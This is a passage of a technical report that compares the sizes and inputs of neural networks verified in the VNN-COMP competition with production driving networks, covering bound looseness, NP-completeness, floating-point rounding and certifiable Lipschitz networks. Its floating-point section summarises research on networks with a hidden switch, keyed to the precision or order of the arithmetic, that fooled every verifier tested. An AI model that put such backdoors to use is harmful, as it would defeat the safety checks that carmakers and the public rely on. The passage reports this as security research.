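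The chip's speed limits which networks it can run. VGG16, the image classifier from the earlier example, needs about 31 billion operations for one 224 × 224 image. An eight-megapixel frame has about 165 times as many pixels, so running VGG16's layers over all of it would take about five trillion operations. Even at its full rated speed, the chip would process only about one frame per second, too slow for emergency braking.

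MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones, has about 3.5 million parameters and needs 0.6 billion operations for the small image. It would need about 100 billion for the full frame, which allows up to 50 frames a second. A front-camera module could therefore run networks with a few million parameters at full resolution, or larger networks on a reduced image or on parts of the full one.

This is an inference from the chip, and Mobileye's actual networks may be quite different. But it suggests that the smallest production networks overlap in size with the VNN-COMP networks, where even the small sign classifiers have one to two million parameters.

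### Sign classifiers that work on small crops

The three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition each take as input an image of a single sign, 30 to 64 pixels wide. A production system would match them closely if it first located each sign and then passed a small crop to a separate classifier.

In 2019 NVIDIA described a design of this kind, in which a network called WaitNet finds traffic lights and signs in the camera image. A second network, LightNet, then determines the state of each traffic light, and a third, SignNet, identifies the type of each sign. SignNet distinguishes hundreds of types, compared with 43 for the competition's classifiers. NVIDIA offered these networks to carmakers as part of its driving software, which shows that a major supplier considered the design suitable for cars, but not that any particular model on sale used SignNet. Apollo and Autoware, whose driving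 software is public, similarly determine the colour of a traffic light from a crop of the image.

The small input is realistic even with a modern camera. An eight-megapixel image is 3,840 pixels wide, which gives 32 pixels per degree if the camera spreads them evenly over 120 degrees. A sign 60 centimetres across then fills 30 pixels at a distance of about 37 metres and 64 pixels at about 17 metres. Sign crops at those distances are about as small as the images in the German sign benchmark, even though camera resolution has risen a great deal since researchers collected those images.

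Of the networks in production vehicles, current verifiers therefore have the best chance of handling a separate sign classifier. However, the newest systems are moving away from that design. A single network that goes from camera images to steering may have no separate step that crops out a sign and classifies it, and so no small classifier to verify.

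## How far apart are the two sides in parameters, resolution and task?

A separate sign classifier in a car could be about as large as the sign classifiers in VNN-COMP. Production networks for detection and steering are larger in at least one respect, but how much larger depends on the pair compared. The table pairs networks that do similar jobs, and its last two columns show how many times larger the production network is.

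| Task | Network posed to verifiers | Production network | Gap in parameters | Gap in input values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a cropped sign | Competition's classifiers: 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | Separate sign module: size undisclosed, crops of similar size | Unknown | About 1 |
| Detecting many objects | Small YOLO: size unknown, 52 × 52 pixels | Front-camera module: perhaps a few million parameters, up to 3840 × 2160 pixels | Unknown | Up to 3,100 |
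| Detecting one object | Runway detector: 16.9 million parameters, 256 × 256 pixels | The same front-camera module | Probably below 1 | Up to 130 |
| Steering | Highway networks of Ghalan and colleagues: about 10,000 and 89,000 parameters, 84 × 28 pixels | openpilot on the comma four: 27 to 42 million parameters, two images of 256 × 128 pixels | 300 to 4,200 | 28 |
| Steering | ResNet18: about 11 million parameters, 80 × 64 grey pixels | The same openpilot model | 2.5 to 4 | 38 |
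| Steering | The same ResNet18 | Tesla's version 15: about 10 billion parameters, seven 5-megapixel cameras | 900 | 6,800 |

The sign classifiers match production in input size, but no tool has proved anything about them. For detection, the gaps in input size are upper limits, because a front-camera module may shrink the image or process only parts of it. The module's parameter count is a guess based on the speed of Mobileye's chip.

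For steering, the choice of verified network alone changes the gap in parameters by a factor of 100 or more. Tesla's row has the weakest evidence, because the parameter count is second-hand and the camera figures come from an example in a talk. Tesla's engineers gave a total of one billion parameters for all their networks in 2022, which would make the parameter gap a factor of about 90.

Verifiers can also prove properties of networks larger than one used in a car. VGG16 has about four times as many parameters as openpilot's standard model, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's VGG16 instances in 2026.

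### A multi-camera model as a measuring stick

Carmakers rarely disclose both the parameter count and the input size of the same network, so a published research model is a better basis for comparison. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that takes six colour images of 1600 × 900 pixels, together covering the full circle around the car. This amounts to 25.9 million input values at one moment. The version that ignores earlier images has 68.7 million parameters.

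BEVFormer runs an ordinary image network on each camera image, then fills in a top-down grid of 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide. For each cell, it projects points at four heights into the images and collects features near those points. It predicts three-dimensional boxes, each with a speed, from the finished grid, and can also mark out roads and lanes.

| Compared with | Parameters | Input values |
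|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | BEVFormer has half as many | 172 times as many |
| openpilot on the comma four | About twice as many | 132 times as many |
| Small YOLO in VNN-COMP | Unknown | 3,200 times as many |

By parameter count, BEVFormer is an unremarkable network, smaller than one that already has proofs. But it needs about 1,300 billion operations for each set of images, some 40 times as many as VGG16 needs for its single small image. (The ratio is about 80 if Li and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation.)

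A network that takes longer to run also takes longer to verify. On a V100, a graphics card that VNN-COMP offers, BEVFormer processes 1.7 sets of images per second, so a five-minute time limit would allow about 500 ordinary runs. Interval bounds, the kind that needs the least computation, take roughly twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run. A verifier could therefore bound about 250 pieces of the problem, slightly fewer than the 256 produced by eight rounds of splitting in two.

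BEVFormer's design also makes it harder to verify. After the first layer of the grid, the points where the network samples the camera images depend partly on image content it has already processed, so a small change to an image can move them. A verifier then has to bound the result for every position a point could move to. The full version of BEVFormer also carries its grid over from one moment to the next, with 256 numbers per cell. A property of a single moment therefore has to cover 10.2 million numbers carried over from the previous grid as well as 25.9 million camera values.

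BEVFormer is not a production network, and its speed of 1.7 sets of images per second would be far too slow for driving. A network fast enough for driving may use smaller images, but Autoware's METEOR, with eight cameras, still takes 8.0 million input values.

### The same layers on eight cameras

Image size affects a verifier mainly through the number of activations. On a 224 × 224 image, VGG16's 13 convolutional layers produce about 13.5 million activations. The first two layers produce 3.2 million each, together nearly half the total. Later layers have more filters but produce fewer activations because they work on smaller grids.

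Suppose the same layers processed images from eight cameras of 1280 × 960 pixels, the arrangement Tesla described in 2021.

| | One 224 × 224 image | Eight 1280 × 960 images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | 9.8 million |
| Convolutional parameters | 14.7 million | 14.7 million |
| Activations in these layers | 13.5 million | 2.65 billion |
| Memory for a lower and an upper 32-bit bound on each | 0.11 GB | 21 GB |

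The number of activations grows 196-fold, in proportion to the number of pixels, while the number of parameters stays the same. The bounds alone for one piece of the problem would take up most of the memory on the 24 GB card that most teams used in VNN-COMP. With the small image, the same card could hold the bounds for more than 200 pieces.

(The calculation leaves out VGG16's fully connected layers, which hold the other 124 million parameters. They need a fixed input size. Stretching the first of them to fit the larger images would take about 20 billion weights.)

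A verifier can save some of this memory. Plain interval bounds need only two neighbouring layers in memory at a time, which here would take about 10 GB. The tighter linear bounds in α,β-CROWN need more, because the verifier reuses the limits on each ReLU's input when it works back from the output to the image. This backward pass also needs memory for its coefficients. For a single output number, storing one coefficient for each activation in the first layer would take another 2.5 GB.

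The 21 GB figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any car, because real driving networks usually shrink their images early. Halving the width and height of each image would cut it to about 5 GB. Memory use during training gives a rough check on the order of magnitude, because training also keeps many activations in memory. Li and colleagues report about 20 GB for training BEVFormer without past images.

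### One label or a whole scene

A verifier for a sign classifier with 43 classes has to prove that the correct class scores higher than the other 42. Correct output is much harder even to specify for a driving network, because a scene contains many objects and the network may list them in any order.

For a network like BEVFormer, a useful property would need at least two parts. One would require that the network misses nothing:

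for every allowed set of images and every real object, some box of the right class lies within 2 metres of the object

Li and colleagues use the same distance of 2 metres when they count how many objects their network finds. The second part would require every confident box to belong to a real object, since a car that brakes for nothing can also cause a crash. The competition's small detector has to satisfy only something like the first part, for one object, with no condition on where the box is.

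A proof of both parts would still cover only one moment. Tracking requires the network to recognise the same vehicle from one image to the next, and a planned path depends on how all road users move. To cover a few seconds, a verifier would have to bound several consecutive runs of the network. Any looseness in the bounds after the first run would carry into the second through the stored grid and grow with each later run.

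A network that ignored past images would be easier to verify but would perform worse. When objects are at most 40% visible, BEVFormer detects over 6 percentage points more of them than the version without past images does.

### Pixel changes, weather and occlusion

The conditions that worry a carmaker have no formula as simple as the one for local robustness.

Ghalan and colleagues tried to model fog with a standard physical formula in which an object's contrast fades with distance. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy road quite well (R² = 0.848), but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a proof about one would have been poor evidence about the other. Formulas for night had the same problem. They also considered a collection of real photographs that pairs bad-weather views with clear ones, but each pair's photographs come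 from separate drives, so the camera position and traffic change along with the weather.

The blends of clear and foggy images that they used instead only approximate thinner fog. Suppose full fog leaves a distant car with 4% of its contrast and a nearer one with 64%. In the standard model, fog half as dense would leave them with the square roots of those figures, 20% and 80%. An even blend leaves them with 52% and 82%, so the distant car is much too easy to see. A blend that is 83% foggy image gives the distant car the correct 20% but leaves the nearer one with 70%, so no blend matches the thinner fog at both distances.

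When Ghalan and colleagues lowered the sun below the horizon, the simulator switched on the car's headlights. About a quarter of the pixels became brighter and the rest darker, so dimming a daytime image would not have produced the same picture.

Occlusion is harder still, because the covering object can look like anything and appear anywhere. In a 1280 × 960 image, a patch of 100 × 100 pixels has about a million possible positions. At every position, each of the patch's 30,000 colour values could take any level. In the competition's vision-transformer problems, by comparison, 3,072 values may each change by one brightness step. The property must also limit how much of a pedestrian or other target the patch may cover, since no network can find one that is completely hidden.

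### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds after nearly every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, a chip that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run.

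Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples at VNN-COMP in 2025 violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that only fifth and sixth place swapped in the ranking. Individual answers changed somewhat more. In the regular track, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA together lost 32 of their 3,382 proofs accepted under the strict rule, about 1%, when the looser rule was applied. α,β-CROWN lost none of its 1,493. The 32 proofs may still be correct in exact arithmetic, since a counterexample accepted only because of the tolerance might not violate the original property. But at such a small margin, a different machine could give a different answer.

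In 2026 the organisers began checking every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, on an ordinary processor. This makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but carmakers can't use them to determine what the chip in a car would compute.

Someone could also exploit the difference. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to construct adversarial images for small image classifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the precision or order of the arithmetic. Such a network behaves as intended in exact arithmetic but misbehaves on a particular kind of machine. The switch fooled every verifier they tested. They also proved that correct bounds on the exact output need not contain the output that a machine computes.

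The hidden switch works only if an attacker can design the network's weights. In a network the carmaker trains itself, ordinary 32-bit rounding should matter mainly where a property only just holds. A proof that the correct class wins by a clear margin would allow for such errors.

Vehicles often use much coarser numbers, such as 8-bit ones. Suppose a network's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and 8-bit storage rounds each to the nearest of 256 levels. Each weight can then be off by up to about 0.002. A neuron that adds up 576 inputs between 0 and 1, as in VGG16's second layer, could shift by as much as 1.1. The errors mostly cancel, so a typical shift would be nearer 0.03, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. A proof for the original network therefore gives little assurance about the rounded one unless its margin is very large.

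The better option is to verify the 8-bit network itself. Integer sums are the same in any order, so the result would no longer depend on the machine. Szász and colleagues mention integer arithmetic as a possible way to make proofs hold in practice. This is difficult because rounding turns smooth functions into step functions, and each step is a jump like the one in the traffic-sign classifiers' sign function, although much smaller.

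Another approach uses tools made for ordinary software to check the program that runs the network. These tools account for rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts. In one example, the function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at a number just above 15.

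The tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases on average, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest, so roughly a fifth of the verdicts they reached were wrong. The largest network in the collection has 170,000 parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as openpilot's standard model. Manino and colleagues found that the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

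## Does parameter count decide whether a network can be verified?

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. It proved only 123 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

However, the two benchmarks also differ in the properties to be verified, the time limits and how their proposers chose instances, so the contrast doesn't show that transformers are harder to verify by any particular amount.

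### Six benchmarks and how their instances were chosen

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six image or lattice benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are public collections of small images in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The classifiers tested on them are ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. The last row covers six convolutional classifiers trained to be easy to verify.

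| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that may vary | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | One pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
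| Certified training | Not given | Every pixel | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The smallest networks have one of the lowest solved shares, but we can't rank the architectures by these shares because the benchmarks selected their instances differently. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each found a counterexample. It also removed the images that a basic form of linear bound propagation could easily verify. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed the easy proofs but kept some instances with counterexamples. Stanley Bak, who proposed the VGG16 benchmark, chose images and pixels at random and mentions no such filter.

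The certified-training benchmark shows how much the selection of properties matters. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier solved 95% of these 60,000 properties. Kaulen then grouped them by running time and drew ten per network, six of which had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the selected properties. The competition also had a shorter time limit, averaging six minutes, but it used the same networks.

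The ResNets are a fairer comparison for the transformers because the same team prepared all three benchmarks, gave each instance 100 seconds and removed the easy proofs. Of the instances that were not falsified, α,β-CROWN proved 86% for TinyImageNet, 76% for CIFAR-100 and 62% for the transformers. The ResNets did better even though they have at least 33 times as many parameters. Some of that advantage may come from training, because the team trained the CIFAR-100 networks with linear bounds. The radii may also differ.

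### What the VGG16 proofs cover

VGG16 sorts images into 1,000 categories. Ladner and colleagues don't report the radius ε or how many instances perturb one pixel, how many perturb several and how many perturb all of them, but the running times fall into two clear groups.

| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT and NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 | All proved, in about 9 to 26 seconds each | All proved, in about 35 seconds each | All proved, in 35 to 63 seconds each |
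| Last three | All proved, in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each | One proved, in 1,059 seconds | None proved |

The most likely explanation for the jump is that only a few pixels can change in the first 15 instances, while many or all can change in the last three. A difference in radius could also cause it.

α,β-CROWN proved every instance, so it must have at least one proof in which the whole 224 × 224 image can vary. That proof may have little practical use if its radius is as tiny as in the runway proofs of Cohen and colleagues.

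The longer time limit also helped with VGG16, whose instances had 20 minutes on average. With the transformers' limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN would have proved 15 of the 18.

When a property lets only one pixel vary, most of VGG16's activations stay fixed. The pixel falls under each of the first layer's 64 filters at no more than nine positions, so at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million activations can change. The affected area grows with each layer, but across all 13 convolutional layers at most about 410,000 of the 13.5 million activations, or 3%, can change. The verifier can compute the rest exactly, as in an ordinary run of the network.

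### Lattice networks with 67 million parameters

The lattice networks proposed by James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, show even more clearly that parameter count can be misleading. Each network has two inputs between −2 and 2 and a single output, which the property requires to stay above or below a limit. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 instances, with 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The networks range from 17,000 to 67 million parameters and are apparently listed from smallest to largest, yet the first proof in the list took 1.0 second and the last took 7.6 seconds.

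Many of those parameters are zeros. A lattice network consists of several separate paths, a structure many verifiers cannot read, so Ferlez stacked the paths into one fully connected network. That network stores a weight for every possible connection, including a zero for each one that doesn't exist, and these zeros don't widen the bounds.

With only two inputs, splitting the input ranges is also practical. Network size still slowed some tools. NNV proved eight of the 20 true properties, and its proofs took from 37 seconds to more than nine minutes.

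### How bounds become loose

What does make a network hard starts with the width of the bounds. Suppose every input value may change by ε in either direction, so that its range is 2ε wide. A neuron in the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With interval bounds, the width of its range is

2ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights. If the absolute weights of every neuron add up to 2, the width can double at each layer. After ten layers it has grown 1,024-fold, and after 20 layers about a million-fold. At ε = 1/255, a range that starts 0.008 wide could be about 8 wide after ten layers. Linear bounds grow more slowly because they keep track of some of the cancellation that intervals ignore.

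Doubling the radius ε doubles the widths of the bounds in the first layer and usually has at least a similar effect in later layers.

Wider ranges leave more ReLUs that could be either on or off. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 for the original image. If its range extends 0.3 in each direction, the input stays positive and the ReLU is always on. If the range extends 0.6, the input can also be negative, so the verifier has to relax the ReLU with straight-line limits or split it into an "on" case and an "off" case.

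For an input between −l and u, with both numbers positive, the straight line above the ReLU is too high by at most

lu / (l + u).

The error is up to 2 for a range from −4 to 4, but less than 0.1 for a range from −0.1 to 4. A neuron that is only just undecided therefore adds little error, so the number of undecided neurons is only a rough measure of difficulty. The errors also widen the ranges in the next layer, which can leave more neurons undecided there. As a result, a modest increase in radius or depth can make a provable property unprovable.

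### Undecided neurons and the number of cases

With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2^k cases. Twenty neurons give up to about a million, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. A network with millions of ReLUs can have fewer undecided neurons than a much smaller one if the property being verified allows only tiny input changes or if training kept most neurons firmly on or off.

Verifiers rarely need to check all 2^k cases, partly because fixing one early neuron as on or off narrows the ranges of later ones and may decide some of them. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of a case that need no further work and tightens the remaining bounds. It cut total running time by more than half on one kind of control problem, without changing the networks.

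Another VNN-COMP benchmark comes close to isolating the effect of undecided neurons. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote a program, Relusplitter, that rebuilds a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs. A small example shows how this is possible. If a neuron's input z always lies between 2 and 6, its ReLU is always on and returns z. The same value equals

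max(z − 4, 0) − max(4 − z, 0) + 4,

but the two ReLUs in this formula have inputs between −2 and 2, so both are undecided. A verifier that bounds them separately has lost information that it had before.

The benchmark mixes original and rebuilt networks, with 13,000 to 625,000 parameters, and has 96 true properties. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which can split neurons, proved all 96. SuperSimple, which computes linear bounds but never splits neurons, proved 28, though its lack of a graphics card may explain part of the difference. The rebuilt networks give the same outputs as the originals on every input, so they are harder to verify only because of how they compute those outputs.

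### What NP-completeness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, as in a search for a counterexample. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size.

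The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is 0 or 1, and each clause lists three conditions of which at least one must hold. Take the clause "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 1, or x₃ is 0". A single ReLU can detect whether it fails:

max(x₃ − x₁ − x₂, 0)

This equals 1 if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A network with one such ReLU per clause, and a few more to rule out fractional inputs, can compute whether all the clauses hold. Finding an input that makes the network output "yes" solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

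VNN-COMP includes networks built on this principle. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each, and encoded each puzzle as a network with one hidden layer. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible combinations of zeros and ones. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, gave the correct answer for all 100 networks within a time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

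NP-completeness means that, unless someone finds a fast method for all of NP, no complete verifier can be guaranteed to finish quickly on every network. A carmaker therefore could not assume that next year's network will be as easy to verify as this year's. But the theorem concerns only the worst cases, and trained networks may be far from those. It doesn't imply that every instance takes an enormous amount of time, or that a larger network is always harder to verify than a smaller one. It also leaves room for incomplete verifiers that are fast and prove many true properties.

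### Why attention is difficult

The two vision transformers have only two and three layers, so depth does not explain why they are hard to verify. Their attention layers multiply two uncertain quantities, which an ordinary convolution doesn't do.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. For each patch i, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, known as the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, it then computes

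sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant patch j is to patch i. The second formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the third uses these shares to mix the values. A convolution multiplies its inputs by weights that are fixed after training, whereas the queries, keys, shares and values here all vary with the image.

If two numbers each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. Linear bounds on the product add a further error of up to a quarter of the two widths multiplied together, even when the verifier uses the best available pair of bounds on each side. Here that error is at most 0.01. If both ranges were ten times as wide, it could reach 1, which is 100 times as large. The error from linear bounds on a ReLU grows only in proportion to the width of its input range.

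Splitting also helps less with products than with ReLUs. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so one split makes its approximation exact. A product is curved, so halving the ranges of both factors only cuts the approximation error to a quarter. The verifier can keep splitting while the property remains undecided, but no fixed number of cases makes every product exact.

Even tiny networks compute many products. The three-layer network cuts a 32 × 32 image into 16 patches, each 8 pixels wide, and has three sets of queries and keys per layer. It therefore computes at least 2,304 scores, each a sum of products. The other transformer uses patches 16 pixels wide and computes only 96 scores if it adds no extra patch.

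The α,β-CROWN team had already made both networks easier to verify by making them small and replacing layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation would add another uncertain operation because it divides by a quantity computed from the current image. Batch normalisation instead uses constants fixed during training.

### One tool's 200 transformer proofs

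One result conflicts with this account. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds each. Vibecheck, the closest tool behind α,β-CROWN, proved 111. If ACT's answers are correct, these transformers are easy to verify with a method the other tools lack.

ACT's other results give reasons for doubt. It proved 35 CIFAR-100 instances to α,β-CROWN's 127. It also entered the VGG16, TinyImageNet and certified-training benchmarks but solved no instances in them. The transformer benchmark excluded images that basic linear bounds could easily prove, yet ACT's nearly constant running time suggests that it did about the same amount of work for each image, with little or no splitting.

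Ladner and colleagues also list ten answers from ACT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Three concern small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. At least two of these must be faulty counterexamples, because ACT correctly falsified all but one of the false properties. The other seven concern classifiers of distorted handwritten digits. ACT proved every property that holds for these classifiers, so all seven errors involve false properties. They could be false proofs or faulty counterexamples, and the published totals don't show which.

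Errors elsewhere do not show that the transformer proofs are wrong. α,β-CROWN also had one penalised answer in the competition, and NeuralSAT had 94. As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the computed bounds. This can expose some mistakes but cannot prove that the bounds hold for all inputs.

The competition could not settle the matter. Only a counterexample can refute a proof there, and the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images for which its attack found a counterexample. The team warns that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT did not take part in 2025, so it has no result from the previous year.

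No independent check of the 200 proofs appears to have been published. ACT is open source, so other researchers could run it on transformers with deliberately hidden counterexamples. This kind of test already exists, and if ACT reported a proof for one of those transformers, that would reveal an error. For now, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the more cautious figure for what verifiers can prove about these networks.

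### Size and training

Kaulen's certified-training networks offer a better test of the effect of size than any comparison between benchmarks. For each data set and radius, they include a standard seven-layer network and a wider version trained by the same method. α,β-CROWN attempted to verify each network on all 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. "Certified accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved local robustness.

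| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

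Network size does matter here. Widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius and increased it by 70% on TinyImageNet, but made no difference at the larger CIFAR-10 radius.

The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. If they all occurred on correctly classified images, the standard network is robust on 66.0% to 72.6% of the test images and the wide one on 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network's certified accuracy may be lower only because the verifier ran out of time more often.

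The networks for a radius of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those for 2/255, even though the allowed changes were four times as large and bounds grow with the radius. This is probably because each network was trained for its own radius.

The training method, MTL-IBP, combines two measures of error:

total error = (1 − λ) × error under attack + λ × error according to interval bounds

The first term uses altered images that an attack has found. The second uses the worst scores that interval bounds allow, whether or not any real image produces them. Training reduces the second term by choosing weights that keep the bounds narrow, which tends to leave fewer ReLUs undecided. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second term counts. A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but restricts the functions it can learn.

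Even with this training, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out after 1,000 seconds. Those timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing. Kaulen describes complete verification as a bottleneck for this line of research, since a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its guarantees in a reasonable time.

Making these networks verifiable greatly reduces their accuracy. The TinyImageNet networks classify about 41% to 42% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for about 28% of pictures there is a proof that the classification stays correct under changes of up to one brightness step. About a third of the pictures they classify correctly therefore lack a proof. On CIFAR-10, where classifiers trained only for accuracy have long exceeded 95%, the networks for 2/255 reach 84% to 85%, and those for 8/255 reach only about 57%.

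These figures do not carry over directly to driving. Classifying tiny images into 200 categories is a different task from finding vehicles on a road, and the loss of accuracy might be smaller for an easier task or a smaller radius. But a carmaker would have to measure that loss before using such training, because proofs about slightly altered images would not make up for missing more pedestrians in ordinary ones.

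## Can a different network or a weaker guarantee reach production size?

Guarantees already exist for networks with more than a billion parameters, but every method of getting them involves a tradeoff. Developers can build the network so that a guarantee is easy to compute, accept a statement about random samples instead of every input, or reduce the computation a proof needs by dividing it or using more compact bounds.

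| Approach | Largest example | Works on the network already in a car? | Tried on driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a certifiable network | Image classifier, 2 billion parameters | No | No |
| Draw random samples | Street-scene segmentation, 65.9 million parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Make the proof cheaper | Language model, 124 million parameters | In principle | Only for the last layers of a network |

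### How a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If L = 1, moving an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 moves the network's list of class scores by at most 0.3. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of networks built around this idea, give the radius within which the label cannot change:

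certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a sign a score of 1.9 for "speed limit 50" and 1.2 for "speed limit 80". The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The √2 comes from the smallest change that closes the gap, which lowers the first score by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35. That moves the list of scores by √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.49, and because L = 1, the image has to move at least as far.

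The calculation takes one ordinary run of the network, whatever its size, without splitting cases or storing bounds.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a safe estimate, but it is usually far too high because the overestimate grows with each layer, as it does with interval bounds. If each of 16 layers could double a change in its input, the radius in the example would shrink to less than 0.00001.

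Ordinary training doesn't help either, because a large margin can disappear over a tiny distance. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on one image but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a margin of only about 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

### A certifiable network with two billion parameters

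Orthogonal matrices avoid the loose estimate. They represent rotations and reflections, which leave every distance unchanged, so a stack of them has L = 1 exactly. But an ordinary training step adds a correction to each matrix and usually makes it non-orthogonal.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced that step with one that moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. They also dropped convolutions, after proving that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. Their network combines neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels one step up, down, left or right. It replaces the ReLU with an absolute value on three quarters of the channels, an operation that never moves two values further apart.

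The researchers tested it on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a separate network for each ℓ2 radius.

| Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Even the best of these networks is less accurate than VGG16, which has a fourteenth as many parameters and classifies about 71% of ImageNet images correctly. Networks trained for ordinary verifiers show a similar loss of accuracy.

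Doubling the parameters added only about one percentage point of certified accuracy. BRONet, an earlier certifiable network with only 86 million parameters, reaches 40.7% at the smaller radius when its training includes artificially generated pictures. That score falls between those of the two LipNeXt networks, but BRONet had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues used no generated pictures for ImageNet. When they tested LipNeXt on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they made the network four times as wide, with no sign of levelling off.

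### How small the certified changes are

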